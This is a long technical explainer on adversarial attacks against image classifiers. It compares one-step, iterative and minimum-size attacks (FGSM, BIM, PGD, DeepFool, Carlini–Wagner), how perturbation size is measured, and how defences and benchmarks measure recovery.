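# One-step, iterative and black-box adversarial attacks: how large their perturbations are and how well defences undo them

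## Adversarial perturbations, attack steps and what counts as recovery

An adversarial example is an input deliberately altered to make a machine-learning model get it wrong. Most research concerns image classifiers, which assign each picture one label from a fixed list. The perturbation is the difference between the altered image and the original, and it is usually so slight that a person would still name the object correctly.

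Adversarial attacks are older than today's neural networks. A 2025 taxonomy from NIST, the US standards institute, lists early cases from 1988 and, for the linear classifiers in spam filters, from 2004. In 2013, Szegedy and colleagues and Biggio and colleagues independently found that gradients are an effective way to compute adversarial inputs for neural networks as well as linear models. An attacker can now take one step along a gradient, refine the change over many small steps, or, without access to gradients, search by querying the model. Many defences try to clean the image before it reaches the classifier. The attack method affects both the size of the perturbation and how often cleaning restores the right label. Comparisons between papers easily go wrong because researchers use "size" and "recovery" in several senses.

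### The gradient and two measures of size

Training a classifier requires a loss, a number $J(\theta, x, y)$ that is large when the model with parameters $\theta$ does badly at giving image $x$ its correct label $y$. The usual choice, cross-entropy, is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to $y$. Engineers train the model by adjusting $\theta$ to lower the loss, whereas an attacker keeps $\theta$ fixed and changes $x$ to raise the loss.

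The tool for this is the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, $\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y)$, which has one entry for every value in the image. A small increase in a value would raise the loss if its entry is positive, and a small decrease would if its entry is negative. Backpropagation, also used in training, computes all the entries in a single pass.

A colour image holds three values per pixel, for red, green and blue, each between 0 and 255. (Many papers rescale to the range 0 to 1 and write 8/255 for a change of 8.) If $\delta$ is the perturbation and $\delta_i$ its entry for value $i$, the two common measures of size are

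$$\|\delta\|_\infty = \max_i |\delta_i|, \qquad \|\delta\|_2 = \sqrt{\sum_i \delta_i^2}.$$

The L∞ size of a perturbation is the largest change to any one value, and the L2 size is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The two can rank perturbations in opposite orders. Changing a single value by 200 gives a size of 200 by both measures, while changing every value of a 299 × 299 colour image by 1 gives an L∞ size of 1 and an L2 size of about 518.

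Neither number measures what a person notices. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) concede that limits of this kind match real threats poorly. They defend using such limits because they are well-defined, and argue that a model that fails under one will almost certainly fail under more realistic conditions too.

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) uses a linear model to explain why such small changes matter. Suppose the model multiplies each of $n$ input values by a weight and adds up the results. An attacker who moves every value by $\varepsilon$, up where the weight is positive and down where it is negative, raises the sum by $\varepsilon m n$, where $m$ is the average absolute weight. The perturbation's L∞ size stays at $\varepsilon$ however many values there are, but its effect grows with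 $n$. This effect comes from matching the signs of the changes to the signs of the weights, since random noise that moves each value up or down by $\varepsilon$ has the same L∞ and L2 size but an expected effect of zero on the sum.

### One step, many steps: FGSM, BIM and PGD

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced in the same paper, applies that reasoning to a neural network. It treats the loss as if it were linear around the image and takes the best move under an L∞ limit:

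$$x^{adv} = x + \varepsilon \, \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y)\big).$$

The budget $\varepsilon$ is the most that any value may change. The formula uses only the signs of the gradient's entries, so a value that barely affects the loss moves as far as one that affects it a lot. This is correct for a linear loss, because moving each value further in the direction of its sign keeps increasing the loss.

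FGSM is exact for logistic regression, a simple linear classifier. Goodfellow and colleagues trained one to tell handwritten 3s from 7s, and FGSM raised its error rate from 1.6% to 99% at a budget of 0.25 on the 0-to-1 scale, or about 64 out of 255. Deep networks are not linear, and how far a single gradient can be trusted for them is disputed. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that an image and its FGSM version lie in different linear regions of the network, with more non-linearity along the FGSM direction than along a random one. This counts against the linear explanation of why adversarial examples exist, but FGSM still fooled a non-linear digit classifier on 89.4% of images at the same budget of 0.25. The more modest reading is that the first gradient is accurate enough to cause errors, but following it takes a larger perturbation than necessary.

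The obvious remedy is to look again after moving a little. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Examples in the Physical World*, proposed the basic iterative method (BIM), which starts from the original image and repeats

$$x_{N+1} = \mathrm{Clip}_{x,\varepsilon}\Big\{x_N + \alpha \, \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(\theta, x_N, y)\big)\Big\}, \qquad x_0 = x.$$

Each repetition, or step, computes one new gradient for the current image and moves values by the step size $\alpha$. The clipping function then brings back any value that is more than $\varepsilon$ from the original or outside the range 0 to 255. In FGSM the step size equals the budget, whereas BIM sets them separately, and a value can go up on one step and down on the next.

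Kurakin and colleagues set $\alpha = 1$ and used the smaller of $\varepsilon + 4$ and $1.25\varepsilon$ as the number of steps, which gives 10 steps at $\varepsilon = 8$ and 20 at $\varepsilon = 16$. This lets a value change by the full $\varepsilon$ with a few steps to spare. They chose the rule heuristically to limit computation. The number of steps is small by later standards. Carlini and colleagues say that attacks at $\varepsilon = 8$ converge within 100 or 1,000 steps of size 1, and advise doubling the number of steps to check whether the attack improves. Early BIM results may therefore understate how strong iterative attacks can be.

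Projected gradient descent (PGD) is the version that became standard. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote it as

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+S}\Big(x^t + \alpha \, \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(\theta, x^t, y)\big)\Big),$$

where $S$ is the set of allowed perturbations and $\Pi$ moves a point that has left the set back to the nearest point inside it. Some accounts, among them *Closeness and Uncertainty Aware Adversarial Examples Detection in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2020), contrast this projection with BIM's clipping. Under an L∞ limit the two operations are the same, because the nearest allowed point is the one that clipping each value separately would give. The real difference is the starting point. PGD begins at $x^0 = x + U(-\varepsilon, +\varepsilon)$, the original image plus uniform random noise within the budget,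 and a careful attacker runs it from several such points. Apart from that random first move, Carlini and colleagues regard BIM and PGD as nearly identical, and they advise against counting them as two independent tests of a defence.

Mądry and colleagues used the random starts to explore the loss surface that the attack climbs. From 100,000 starting points around a single image, the final losses clustered tightly, with no extreme outliers, but the end points lay far apart, at angles close to 90 degrees from one another. An image thus has many different perturbations of about equal strength, and the starting point determines which one the attack finds. The perturbations also aligned less with the original gradient as the budget grew, which fits the suspicion that FGSM relies on its one gradient too far from the original image.

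Yuan, He and colleagues (2017) point out in their survey *Adversarial Examples* that iterative attacks need more computation and more access to the model than one-step attacks, so an attacker with little time may be able to take only one step.

### A fixed budget, or the smallest change that works

FGSM, BIM and PGD all take $\varepsilon$ as given and try to do as much harm as possible inside it. A different family of attacks asks how little change would suffice. Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024), in *AttackBench*, a benchmark of attack methods, call them fixed-budget and minimum-norm attacks. In symbols, with $f$ for the classifier's label, a fixed-budget attack tries to solve

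$$\max_{\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon} J(\theta, x + \delta, y),$$

and a minimum-size attack tries to solve

$$\min_{\delta} \|\delta\| \quad \text{such that} \quad f(x + \delta) \neq y.$$

The minimum-size problem is the older of the two for neural networks. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) describes how Szegedy and colleagues sought the smallest L2 change that would produce a chosen label. This was too hard to solve directly, so they minimised $c\,\|x - x'\|_2^2$ plus a loss for the chosen label, and searched for the weight $c$ that gave the closest adversarial image. The DeepFool and Carlini–Wagner attacks are also designed to find small perturbations.

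Perturbation size means different things in fixed-budget and minimum-size attacks. In a fixed-budget attack, the experimenter sets the L∞ size $\varepsilon$ beforehand and reports the success rate, which is the share of images fooled at that $\varepsilon$. A minimum-size attack has no cap on the change, so it should almost always succeed, and the experimenter reports the mean or median size needed. FGSM at $\varepsilon = 16$ makes larger perturbations than DeepFool partly because the experimenter chose 16. Some of the extra size may still be useful to the attacker, because a larger perturbation can make the classifier more confident in its mistake.

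Fixed-budget attacks can be compared with attacks that search for the smallest perturbation by running them repeatedly on each image with different values of $\varepsilon$ and keeping the smallest that works. Cinà and colleagues did this for 102 implementations of 20 attacks, allowing each at most 2,000 forward and backward passes through the model per image. An attack scores 100% if it always matches the smallest perturbation that any attack found. On five classifiers of CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs in ten classes, the best BIM implementation scored 94.6% under the L∞ measure, while FGSM scored 62.9%, among the worst results. Even with no cap on $\varepsilon$, FGSM fooled the classifiers on only 97.6% of images, because for the rest no distance along its single direction produced a wrong label.

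So the way experimenters choose budgets does not fully explain the advantage of many steps. The exact scores are less reliable than the ranking, though, because they depend heavily on the code. One refined version of PGD scored 97% on ImageNet (full-sized photographs in 1,000 classes) in one software library but 39.1% in its inventors' own code, which used a different loss by default.

### What twenty steps can add up to

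At equal budgets, a one-step and an iterative perturbation may have the same L∞ size and still differ a good deal in L2 size. A 299 × 299 colour image, the standard input of the Inception v3 classifier that Kurakin and colleagues attacked, contains 299 × 299 × 3 = 268,203 values. At $\varepsilon = 16$, FGSM moves nearly every one of them by 16, for an L2 size of

$$16 \times \sqrt{268{,}203} \approx 8{,}290.$$

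Now take 20 BIM steps of size 1, and suppose that the sign at each value were an independent coin toss on every step. Ups and downs would mostly cancel. The expected square of the total movement of a value after 20 such steps is 20, a typical displacement of about 4.5, and the L2 size comes to

$$\sqrt{20 \times 268{,}203} \approx 2{,}320,$$

which is 3.6 times smaller than the FGSM figure. The L∞ size would hardly reveal it. Among so many values, roughly a hundred would drift the full 16 by chance, and the largest single change would be 16 in both cases.

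Coin tosses are only an illustration. Real gradients are similar from one step to the next, so many values keep moving in the same direction until clipping stops them at the limit. If no sign ever changed, every value would reach 16 after 16 steps and stay there, and BIM would end with the same L2 size as FGSM. Kurakin and colleagues observed that their iterative methods do not always end on the border of the allowed region. The L2 sizes of actual perturbations should therefore fall between the two extremes of 2,320 and 8,290, but the exact size for a given attack has to be measured.

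### Recovery and the destruction rate

A defence that processes the attacked image has succeeded, in the sense relevant here, if the classifier then gives the correct label. That is recovery. To measure it, Kurakin and colleagues defined the destruction rate. Let $C(X, y)$ be 1 if the classifier labels image $X$ as $y$ and 0 otherwise, and let $T$ be any transformation of the image. Over $n$ images $X^k$ with true labels $y^k$ and attacked versions $X^k_{adv}$,

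$$d = \frac{\sum_{k=1}^{n} C(X^k, y^k)\,\big(1 - C(X^k_{adv}, y^k)\big)\,C\big(T(X^k_{adv}), y^k\big)}{\sum_{k=1}^{n} C(X^k, y^k)\,\big(1 - C(X^k_{adv}, y^k)\big)}.$$

The recovery rate is calculated over the images that the classifier labelled correctly when clean and incorrectly when attacked. It is the fraction of those images that the classifier labels correctly again after the transformation. An image whose label changes from one wrong class to another does not count as recovered, even if a targeted attack no longer produces the label the attacker chose.

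Papers report accuracy after defence more often than the destruction rate. It is the share of all attacked images that the classifier labels correctly after the defence is applied, including images that the attack never fooled it on. For example, a classifier might label 80 of 100 clean images correctly. If a strong attack fools it on 50 of those 80, and a filter restores the correct label on 20 of the 50 and changes no other label, the destruction rate is 40% and accuracy after defence is 50%. If a weak attack fools it on only 10 of the 80 and the same filter restores 4, the destruction rate is still 40%, but accuracy after defence is 74%, because 70 of the 74 correctly labelled images were never fooled by the attack.

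Accuracy on attacked images and the destruction rate also differ in real data. With FGSM at $\varepsilon = 16$, Kurakin and colleagues' classifier correctly labelled 36.4% of attacked images after they were printed and photographed, but the destruction rate was only 12.5%. The destruction rate also ignores any errors the transformation causes on clean images. A filter that corrects the labels of half the attacked images but makes the classifier mislabel a third of the clean ones would still score well, so Carlini and colleagues ask researchers to report accuracy on clean images alongside any claim of robustness.

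A defence can recover an image's correct label without restoring the original pixels. Adding Gaussian noise, one of the transformations that Kurakin and colleagues tried, generally moves an adversarial image further from the original in L2 distance. It can still undo the perturbation's effect on the label when that effect depends on a precise arrangement of small changes.

### What the attacker knows

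Any recovery rate also depends on what the attacker knew when computing the perturbation. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows everything about the model, including its architecture and parameters, and can compute exact gradients. In a black-box attack, the attacker can at most submit inputs and see the outputs, either as scores for each class or as a single label. Without the model's gradients, the attacker can compute the perturbation on a substitute model and hope that it also fools the real one, which is called transfer.

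Attackers also differ in whether they know about the defence. A defence-blind attacker computes the perturbation on the classifier alone, often with full white-box access to it, and does not account for the filter that will later process the image. Many papers call this setting gray-box, a label that NIST uses more broadly for any partial knowledge, such as knowing the architecture without the parameters. Carlini and colleagues call an attacker unaware of the defence "zero-knowledge" and see no justification for studying this case, because resisting such an attacker is the bare minimum and gives no reason to expect that a defence will survive the next attack. That is hard to fault as a judgement about security, but defence-blind experiments still measure how fragile a given kind of perturbation is, and they provide much of the evidence on one-step and iterative attacks.

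*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) defines an adaptive attacker as one who builds the attack after the defence is complete, using knowledge of how it works, and who gets to adapt again if the defenders then change their design. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues circumvented all thirteen published defences they examined, even though the inventors had tried to evaluate them with adaptive attacks. No single strategy would have worked against all thirteen.

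## DeepFool and the fast gradient method: how repeated steps shrink a perturbation

A classifier divides the space of possible images into regions, each with its own label. The smallest perturbation that changes an image's label is the shortest way out of its region, and for a linear classifier a simple formula gives it in one step. In *DeepFool*, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015) applied that formula repeatedly to neural networks and obtained perturbations several times smaller than those of FGSM. Repetition explains only part of the difference, because the two attacks also use the gradient differently and the experiments used different rules to set the size of each attack's perturbations.

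### How DeepFool reaches the boundary

Take a classifier with two labels that computes one number, $f(x) = w^\top x + b$, and chooses the label by its sign. The boundary is the flat surface where $f(x) = 0$. From an image $x_0$, the shortest route to it runs along the weights $w$:

$$r_* = -\frac{f(x_0)}{\|w\|_2^2}\, w, \qquad \|r_*\|_2 = \frac{|f(x_0)|}{\|w\|_2}.$$

A neural network has curved boundaries, but close to any one image it behaves roughly like a linear classifier whose weights are the gradient of $f$. DeepFool uses this approximation for one move at a time:

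1. Compute $f$ and its gradient at the current image.
2. Move to the nearest point where the linear approximation equals zero, using the formula above with the gradient in place of $w$.
3. Check the label. If it has not changed, go back to the first step from the new point.

The perturbation is the sum of all the moves. The moves often end on the boundary, so Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues multiply the sum by 1.02 to cross it.

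With more than two labels, each wrong label $k$ has its own boundary. DeepFool computes the gap $f'_k$ between the score of $k$ and the score of the current label, and the difference $w'_k$ between the gradients of those two scores. The estimated distance to the boundary is $|f'_k| / \|w'_k\|_2$, and the attack moves towards the closest one. The closest boundary may not belong to the label with the second-highest score. For example, a label that trails by 6 points is 2 units away if its gap closes by 3 points per unit, while a label that trails by 4 points is 4 units away if its gap closes by 1 point per unit.

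With two labels, DeepFool is a form of Newton's method, which finds where a function equals zero. Unlike BIM, it has no step size to choose, because the estimated distance determines each move. It usually fooled the network in fewer than three rounds. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues note that it is greedy and may miss the smallest perturbation.

The attack can also minimise the L∞ size. Each move then becomes

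$$r_i = \frac{|f'_k|}{\|w'_k\|_1}\, \mathrm{sign}(w'_k),$$

where $\|w'_k\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute values of the entries. This is a sign step like FGSM's, except that its length comes from the estimated distance.

### The 2015 comparison

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues attacked two networks for each of MNIST (small greyscale images of handwritten digits), CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. They divided the size of each perturbation by the size of the image and averaged the results. FGSM has no rule for choosing $\varepsilon$, so they used the smallest $\varepsilon$ at which the network mislabelled 90% of the images. The ratios in the table are FGSM's perturbation size divided by DeepFool's.

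| Network | DeepFool, L2 | FGSM, L2 | Ratio | DeepFool, L∞ | FGSM, L∞ | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet (MNIST) | 0.20 | 1.0 | 5.0 | 0.10 | 0.26 | 2.6 |
| Fully connected (MNIST) | 0.11 | 0.39 | 3.5 | 0.04 | 0.11 | 2.8 |
| Network in Network (CIFAR-10) | 0.023 | 0.12 | 5.2 | 0.008 | 0.024 | 3.0 |
| LeNet (CIFAR-10) | 0.030 | 0.13 | 4.3 | 0.015 | 0.028 | 1.9 |
| CaffeNet (ImageNet) | 0.0027 | 0.035 | 13 | – | – | – |
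| GoogLeNet (ImageNet) | 0.0019 | 0.047 | 25 | – | – | – |

The paper describes DeepFool's perturbations as 5 times smaller than FGSM's in one comparison, which fits three of the four smaller networks fairly well. It describes them as an order of magnitude smaller on ImageNet, which understates the difference for GoogLeNet. FGSM did worst with LeNet on MNIST, where its perturbation was as large as the image itself in L2 norm.

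DeepFool was slower than FGSM, taking 800 milliseconds per image on GoogLeNet compared with 80. But it was much faster than the earlier minimum-perturbation attack of Szegedy and colleagues, which found perturbations of almost the same size. On the Network in Network classifier, DeepFool took 1.1 seconds per image and the earlier attack took more than 50.

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues also found that training on the larger perturbations harmed the networks. They trained the four smaller networks for five more rounds on images perturbed by either DeepFool or FGSM. Training on DeepFool images slightly lowered the error rate on clean test images for all four networks. Training on FGSM images raised it for all four, and for Network in Network it rose from 11.5% to 21.2%. They suspected that the size of the perturbations was the cause, and found that a network trained on DeepFool perturbations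 magnified two or three times ended up less robust than one trained on the originals.

### How much of the gap comes from repetition

For a linear classifier, repetition cannot help at all, because a single step of the right length already lands on the boundary. Yet FGSM and DeepFool still give different L2 sizes. Suppose the weights are $(10, 1, 1, 1)$ and $f(x_0) = 10$, so that the attacker has to lower $f$ by 10. The smallest L2 change is

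$$r_* = -\tfrac{10}{103}\,(10, 1, 1, 1) \approx (-0.97, -0.10, -0.10, -0.10),$$

with an L2 size of about 0.99. FGSM has to move all four values equally. A budget of $\varepsilon$ lowers $f$ by $13\varepsilon$, so it reaches the boundary at $\varepsilon = 10/13 \approx 0.77$, with an L2 size of $0.77 \times \sqrt{4} \approx 1.54$. That is 56% larger. Measured by L∞, the order is reversed, with 0.77 for FGSM and 0.97 for the other perturbation.

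For a linear classifier with $n$ inputs, the sign operation multiplies the smallest L2 size by

$$\frac{\sqrt{n}\,\|w\|_2}{\|w\|_1}.$$

The factor is 1 when all weights have the same absolute value and $\sqrt{n}$ when only one weight differs from zero. If the weights follow a normal distribution centred on zero, it is about 1.25. A factor of 5 would require the gradient to be concentrated in a small part of the image, for example if 4% of the weights had the same absolute value and the rest were zero.

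Both attacks take sign steps in the L∞ half of the table, so this effect disappears there. For the four smaller networks, the ratio is between 1.9 and 3.0 in L∞, compared with between 3.5 and 5.2 in L2. So a good part of the L2 gap on these networks comes from the sign operation. The paper has no L∞ figures for ImageNet, where the L2 gap is largest.

Some of the remaining gap comes from using one $\varepsilon$ for all images. DeepFool's figure is the average perturbation size that individual images needed, whereas FGSM's $\varepsilon$ had to be large enough to fool 90% of them. If the required $\varepsilon$ were spread evenly between zero and some maximum, the average image would need half the maximum, but fooling 90% of the images would take 90% of it, or 1.8 times the average. A few very resistant images would raise the factor further. A shared $\varepsilon$ alone could therefore make the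 perturbations an attack needs look almost twice as large as they are.

A fairer test fits $\varepsilon$ to each image. Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner did this for FGSM and an iterative version close to BIM in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*. They ran both attacks towards every wrong label and kept the smallest successful perturbation. With pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, FGSM needed a mean L∞ size of 0.22 on MNIST and 0.015 on CIFAR-10, while the iterative attack needed 0.14 and 0.0078. FGSM's perturbations were therefore 1.6 and 1.9 times larger. Both attacks use the sign of the gradient and a fitted $\varepsilon$, so this is good evidence that recomputing the gradient shrinks the perturbation. Multiplying these ratios by the factor of 1.8 from the shared $\varepsilon$ gives about 3, near the top of the L∞ ratios in the 2015 table.

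The same source suggests that the ImageNet ratios of 13 and 25 owe a great deal to the shared $\varepsilon$. On Inception v3, FGSM with a fitted $\varepsilon$ produced some wrong label at a mean L∞ size of 0.004, which is one step on the 0-to-255 scale. If FGSM moves all 268,203 values by that amount, the L2 size is about 2.0. DeepFool's mean on the same network was 0.91, so the ratio is only a little over 2. This is a rough check on a different network from the two in the table, but it is hard to reconcile with a tenfold advantage from repeated steps alone. (It cannot settle the L∞ question for ImageNet, because every attack in this untargeted test needed about one step on the scale, and an image file cannot store a smaller change.)

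### Carlini–Wagner: keeping the total distance in the objective

DeepFool always moves to the nearest boundary from where it stands, without asking whether the whole route from the original image could have been shorter. A two-dimensional example shows how this goes wrong. Let

$$f(x_1, x_2) = 1 - x_2 - x_1^2$$

and start at the origin. The gradient there is $(0, -1)$, so DeepFool moves straight to $(0, 1)$. It is now on the boundary, at a distance of 1, and only has to add its final 2%. But the boundary bends towards the origin on both sides, and its nearest points, $(\pm 0.71, 0.5)$, are only 0.87 away.

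Carlini and Wagner's attack, usually shortened to CW, penalises the distance from the original image throughout the search, as the attack of Szegedy and colleagues did. For a chosen wrong label $t$, its L2 version minimises

$$\|\delta\|_2^2 + c \cdot g(x + \delta), \qquad g(x') = \max\Big(\max_{i \neq t} Z(x')_i - Z(x')_t,\; -\kappa\Big).$$

Here $Z(x')_i$ is the network's score for label $i$ before conversion to a probability. With $\kappa = 0$, the second term is positive as long as another label scores higher than $t$, and the search tries to close that gap. Once $t$ has the highest score, the term is zero and the search only has to shrink the perturbation. It does so until another label is about to overtake $t$, and so settles close to the boundary. Carlini and Wagner also suggest starting from several random points near the original, since a search from one point can get stuck. In the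 example above, the search would need a slight push to the left or right to find the shorter routes.

The constant $c$ sets the trade-off between changing the label and keeping the perturbation small. If $c$ is too small, the distance term outweighs the benefit of changing the label and the attack fails. If it is too large, the search moves quickly towards the wrong label but does little to limit the perturbation's size. On MNIST, CW rarely succeeded with $c$ below 0.1. It always succeeded with $c$ above 1, but the perturbations grew.

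Carlini and Wagner therefore use a form of binary search to find the smallest $c$ that works, raising $c$ after a failure and lowering it after a success. When they tested different objectives, they tried 20 values of $c$ per image and ran 10,000 optimisation steps for each, or 200,000 steps per image. In 70% of cases, the smallest successful $c$ gave a perturbation within 5% of the best they could find, and in 98% of cases the perturbation was within 30%.

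Replacing the gap between raw scores with cross-entropy made the average L2 perturbation for random target labels on MNIST about a quarter larger (4.35 against 3.47). The gradient of cross-entropy is tiny near the original image and hundreds of thousands of times larger near the boundary, so no single value of $c$ works all the way from the image to the boundary.

Raising the margin $\kappa$ makes the network's mistake more confident but requires a larger perturbation. At $\kappa = 0$ the search can stop as soon as the score for $t$ equals the highest score among the other labels, while at $\kappa = 20$ it continues until the score for $t$ is 20 points higher than any other. Carlini and Wagner trained two networks on separate halves of MNIST and attacked the first. The share of perturbations that also fooled the second rose steadily as they increased $\kappa$ from 0 to 20, then stayed near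 100%. The smallest perturbation is therefore a poor choice for an attacker who needs to fool a different network too.

CW's perturbations were clearly smaller than DeepFool's. Their mean L2 size, on the 0-to-1 scale, was 1.36 against 2.11 on MNIST, 0.17 against 0.85 on CIFAR-10, and 0.32 against 0.91 on ImageNet. The fivefold difference on CIFAR-10 is as large as the one between FGSM and DeepFool on the same images in 2015, although the networks differed. Part of CW's advantage comes from using much more computation. Its MNIST and CIFAR-10 figures use the smallest perturbation found by separate attacks targeting each of the nine wrong labels, and Carlini and Wagner say that their L2 and L∞ attacks typically ran 10 to 100 times slower than earlier ones.

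### Where more steps stop helping

Most of that effort yields small improvements. Carlini and Wagner report that their optimiser reached 95% of the optimum within 1,000 steps in 92% of cases, and that they ran the other 9,000 for completeness.

Cinà and colleagues also published separate scores for each classifier in their benchmark, which limits attacks to 2,000 passes per image. The table shows the scores for an undefended CIFAR-10 network, using the best-scoring implementation of each attack. The trust region attack adjusts its step length according to how well a simple approximation of the network holds. APGD-T is a version of PGD that adapts its step size and tries several wrong labels in turn.

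| Attack | Passes, L2 | Score, L2 | Passes, L∞ | Score, L∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 60 | 45.5% | 60 | 56.2% |
| DeepFool | 161 | 67.2% | 95 | 67.0% |
| Trust region | 406 | 89.1% | 24 | 84.9% |
| CW | 1,998 | 96.0% | 1,514 | 61.0% |
| BIM | 1,990 | 97.4% | 1,990 | 98.4% |
| APGD-T | 1,115 | 98.9% | 1,366 | 99.5% |

These scores are not ratios of perturbation sizes. Let $\bar d$ be an attack's mean perturbation size over the images that the network first labels correctly, $\bar d_*$ the mean of the smallest sizes that any attack found, and $\varepsilon_0$ the size at which the best attacks have fooled the network on every image. Counting any perturbation larger than $\varepsilon_0$ as $\varepsilon_0$, the score works out as

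$$\frac{\varepsilon_0 - \bar d}{\varepsilon_0 - \bar d_*}.$$

If the hardest image needs a perturbation of 1 and the average image needs 0.2, an attack that averages 0.4 scores 75%, even though its perturbations are twice as large as necessary. A difference of a few points near the top of the scale can therefore mean a noticeable difference in perturbation size.

FGSM's L2 version follows the gradient itself rather than its signs, and the benchmark fits $\varepsilon$ to each image, so neither the sign operation nor a shared $\varepsilon$ can explain the score of 45.5%. The direction of the first gradient is not good enough on a curved network, and a little correction improves the score a lot. The trust region attack reached 84.9% under L∞ with 24 passes, fewer than FGSM used, and a faster version of it reached 87.6% under L2 with 81 passes. The best attacks needed more than 1,000 passes to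 add the last 10 to 15 points.

The table compares different attacks rather than one attack stopped at different points, so it shows diminishing returns only roughly. An attack's design can matter more than the amount of computation, as CW's 61% under L∞ shows. Its implementation can too, since one library's version of CW stopped after 402 passes and scored only 65.3% under L2.

Perturbations level off partly because an attack with a fixed step size, once it reaches the boundary, keeps jumping back and forth across it and cannot settle any closer. None of the attacks that Cinà and colleagues ranked first used a fixed step size. Many newer minimum-size attacks also adjust the budget by smaller amounts as the run goes on, shrinking it after each success and expanding it after each failure. The first few adjustments can halve a perturbation, while the last ones change it by a fraction of a percent.

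The benchmark has since been used to choose attacks, and *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025) relies on it to judge whether robustness tests come close to the smallest possible perturbation. Its successor, *Adversarial Frontiers* (2026), examines the value of extra computation. Scionis, Melis and colleagues combined several minimum-size attacks and kept the smallest perturbation that any of them found for each image. Their algorithm allocates the available passes a few hundred at a time, always to the attack expected to improve most per pass. They chose the combinations on 17 robust networks and tested them on 13 others.

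Tripling the total from 4,000 to 12,000 passes per image raised the average score on the 13 test networks from 98.83% to 99.56% under L2, and from 99.29% to 99.57% under L∞. Hardly any of the extra passes went into longer runs. Under L∞, the main run of each of the two PGD-based attacks stayed at 700 passes, while the passes used to restart them from random points rose from 1,800 to 6,000. After a few hundred steps, restarting from a new point usually helped more than continuing from the old one.

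These results cover only networks trained to resist attacks, and the pool did not include FGSM, DeepFool or CW. Scionis and colleagues also stopped every run after 500 steps and counted the best result in the pool as 100%, so we can't tell from their scores what a much longer run would have found.

They also compared their combinations with AutoAttack, a widely used set of four attacks that tests a network at one fixed budget. At AutoAttack's usual L∞ budget, the minimum-size attacks had no advantage. With 12,000 passes, they did at least as well as AutoAttack on only 5 of the 13 test networks, and accuracy was on average 0.2 percentage points higher than under AutoAttack. But minimum-size attacks show how a network behaves at every budget, which can change how a defence is judged. When Scionis and colleagues varied the L2 budget on CIFAR-10, 17 of the 20 networks moved by at least five places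 in AutoAttack's ranking.

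## Equal-sized steps on ImageNet: the pattern of a perturbation

Two perturbations of the same size can be distributed very differently over an image. At each step, a sign-based attack such as BIM changes nearly every pixel value by the same amount, while an attack that follows the gradient itself changes a few values a lot and most hardly at all. In *Perturbation Analysis of Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks*, Ozbulak, Gasparyan and colleagues (2020) tested how much this difference matters by making different attacks add the same total change at every step.

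### Equal multipliers, then equal changes

They ran targeted attacks on ResNet-50, a standard ImageNet classifier. Each attack repeats

$$X_{n+1} = X_n + \alpha P_n$$

and corrects any value that leaves the valid range. The attacks differ in the direction $P_n$:

- Cross-entropy follows the gradient of the loss for the target label, as Szegedy and colleagues did.
- Cross-entropy sign keeps only the signs of that gradient, as BIM does.
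- Logit follows the gradient of the target's raw score, or logit.
- Logit margin uses the scores of the target and its strongest rival, as CW does, and aims for a lead of 20 points.

Ozbulak and colleagues made 1,000 adversarial images per direction in each of two experiments. In the first, the multiplier $\alpha$ was 0.0005 throughout. But gradients differ greatly in size from one loss to another, so equal multipliers give unequal changes. In the second experiment they therefore reset the multiplier at every step to

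$$\alpha = \frac{5}{\sum_i |P_{n,i}|},$$

which makes the absolute changes in each step add up to 5, with pixel values between 0 and 1. The table shows the mean number of iterations before the network gave the target label, with the standard deviation.

| Direction | Equal multiplier | Equal change |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 114 ± 71 | 55 ± 28 |
| Cross-entropy sign | 80 ± 37 | 116 ± 52 |
| Logit | 134 ± 72 | 80 ± 47 |
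| Logit margin | 126 ± 73 | 95 ± 52 |

The sign-based attack needed the fewest iterations in the first experiment because each of its steps changed the image far more than the other attacks' steps did. Taking the sign turns even tiny gradient entries into 1 or −1. In the second experiment, where all steps changed the image equally, it needed the most iterations. Plain cross-entropy needed the fewest and also had the smallest total L2 perturbation. The standard deviations are large because some images are much harder to attack than others, but with 1,000 images the means are uncertain by only 1 to 2 iterations.

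The two figures for the sign are hard to reconcile. If the images had ResNet-50's usual 224 × 224 pixels, a multiplier of 0.0005 would change their 150,528 values by a total of about 75 per step, 15 times the change in the second experiment. With steps 15 times smaller, the attack should have needed far more than 45% extra iterations. The actual settings may have differed from the published ones, so comparisons within a column are safer than comparisons between columns.

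In the second experiment, 250 iterations took 5.6 to 5.8 seconds for each of the four directions. CW's reputation for slowness therefore comes almost entirely from its long search for the smallest perturbation rather than from its loss.

### What the sign discards

The linear classifier with weights $(10, 1, 1, 1)$ shows why sign steps are inefficient here. Suppose a step may change the four values by a total of 1. A step along the gradient gives 10/13 of the change to the first value and 1/13 to each of the others, and moves the output by $103/13 \approx 7.9$. A sign step gives each value a quarter of the change and moves the output by $13/4 = 3.25$, so it would take about 2.4 times as many sign steps to move the output equally far.

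For a gradient $g$ with $n$ entries, the ratio is

$$\frac{n\,\|g\|_2^2}{\|g\|_1^2},$$

the square of the factor by which the sign operation enlarges an L2 perturbation. It is about 1.57 if the entries follow a normal distribution centred on zero. The measured ratio was 116/55, or 2.1, which would fit a gradient somewhat more concentrated on a few pixels, although the network's curvature also affects it.

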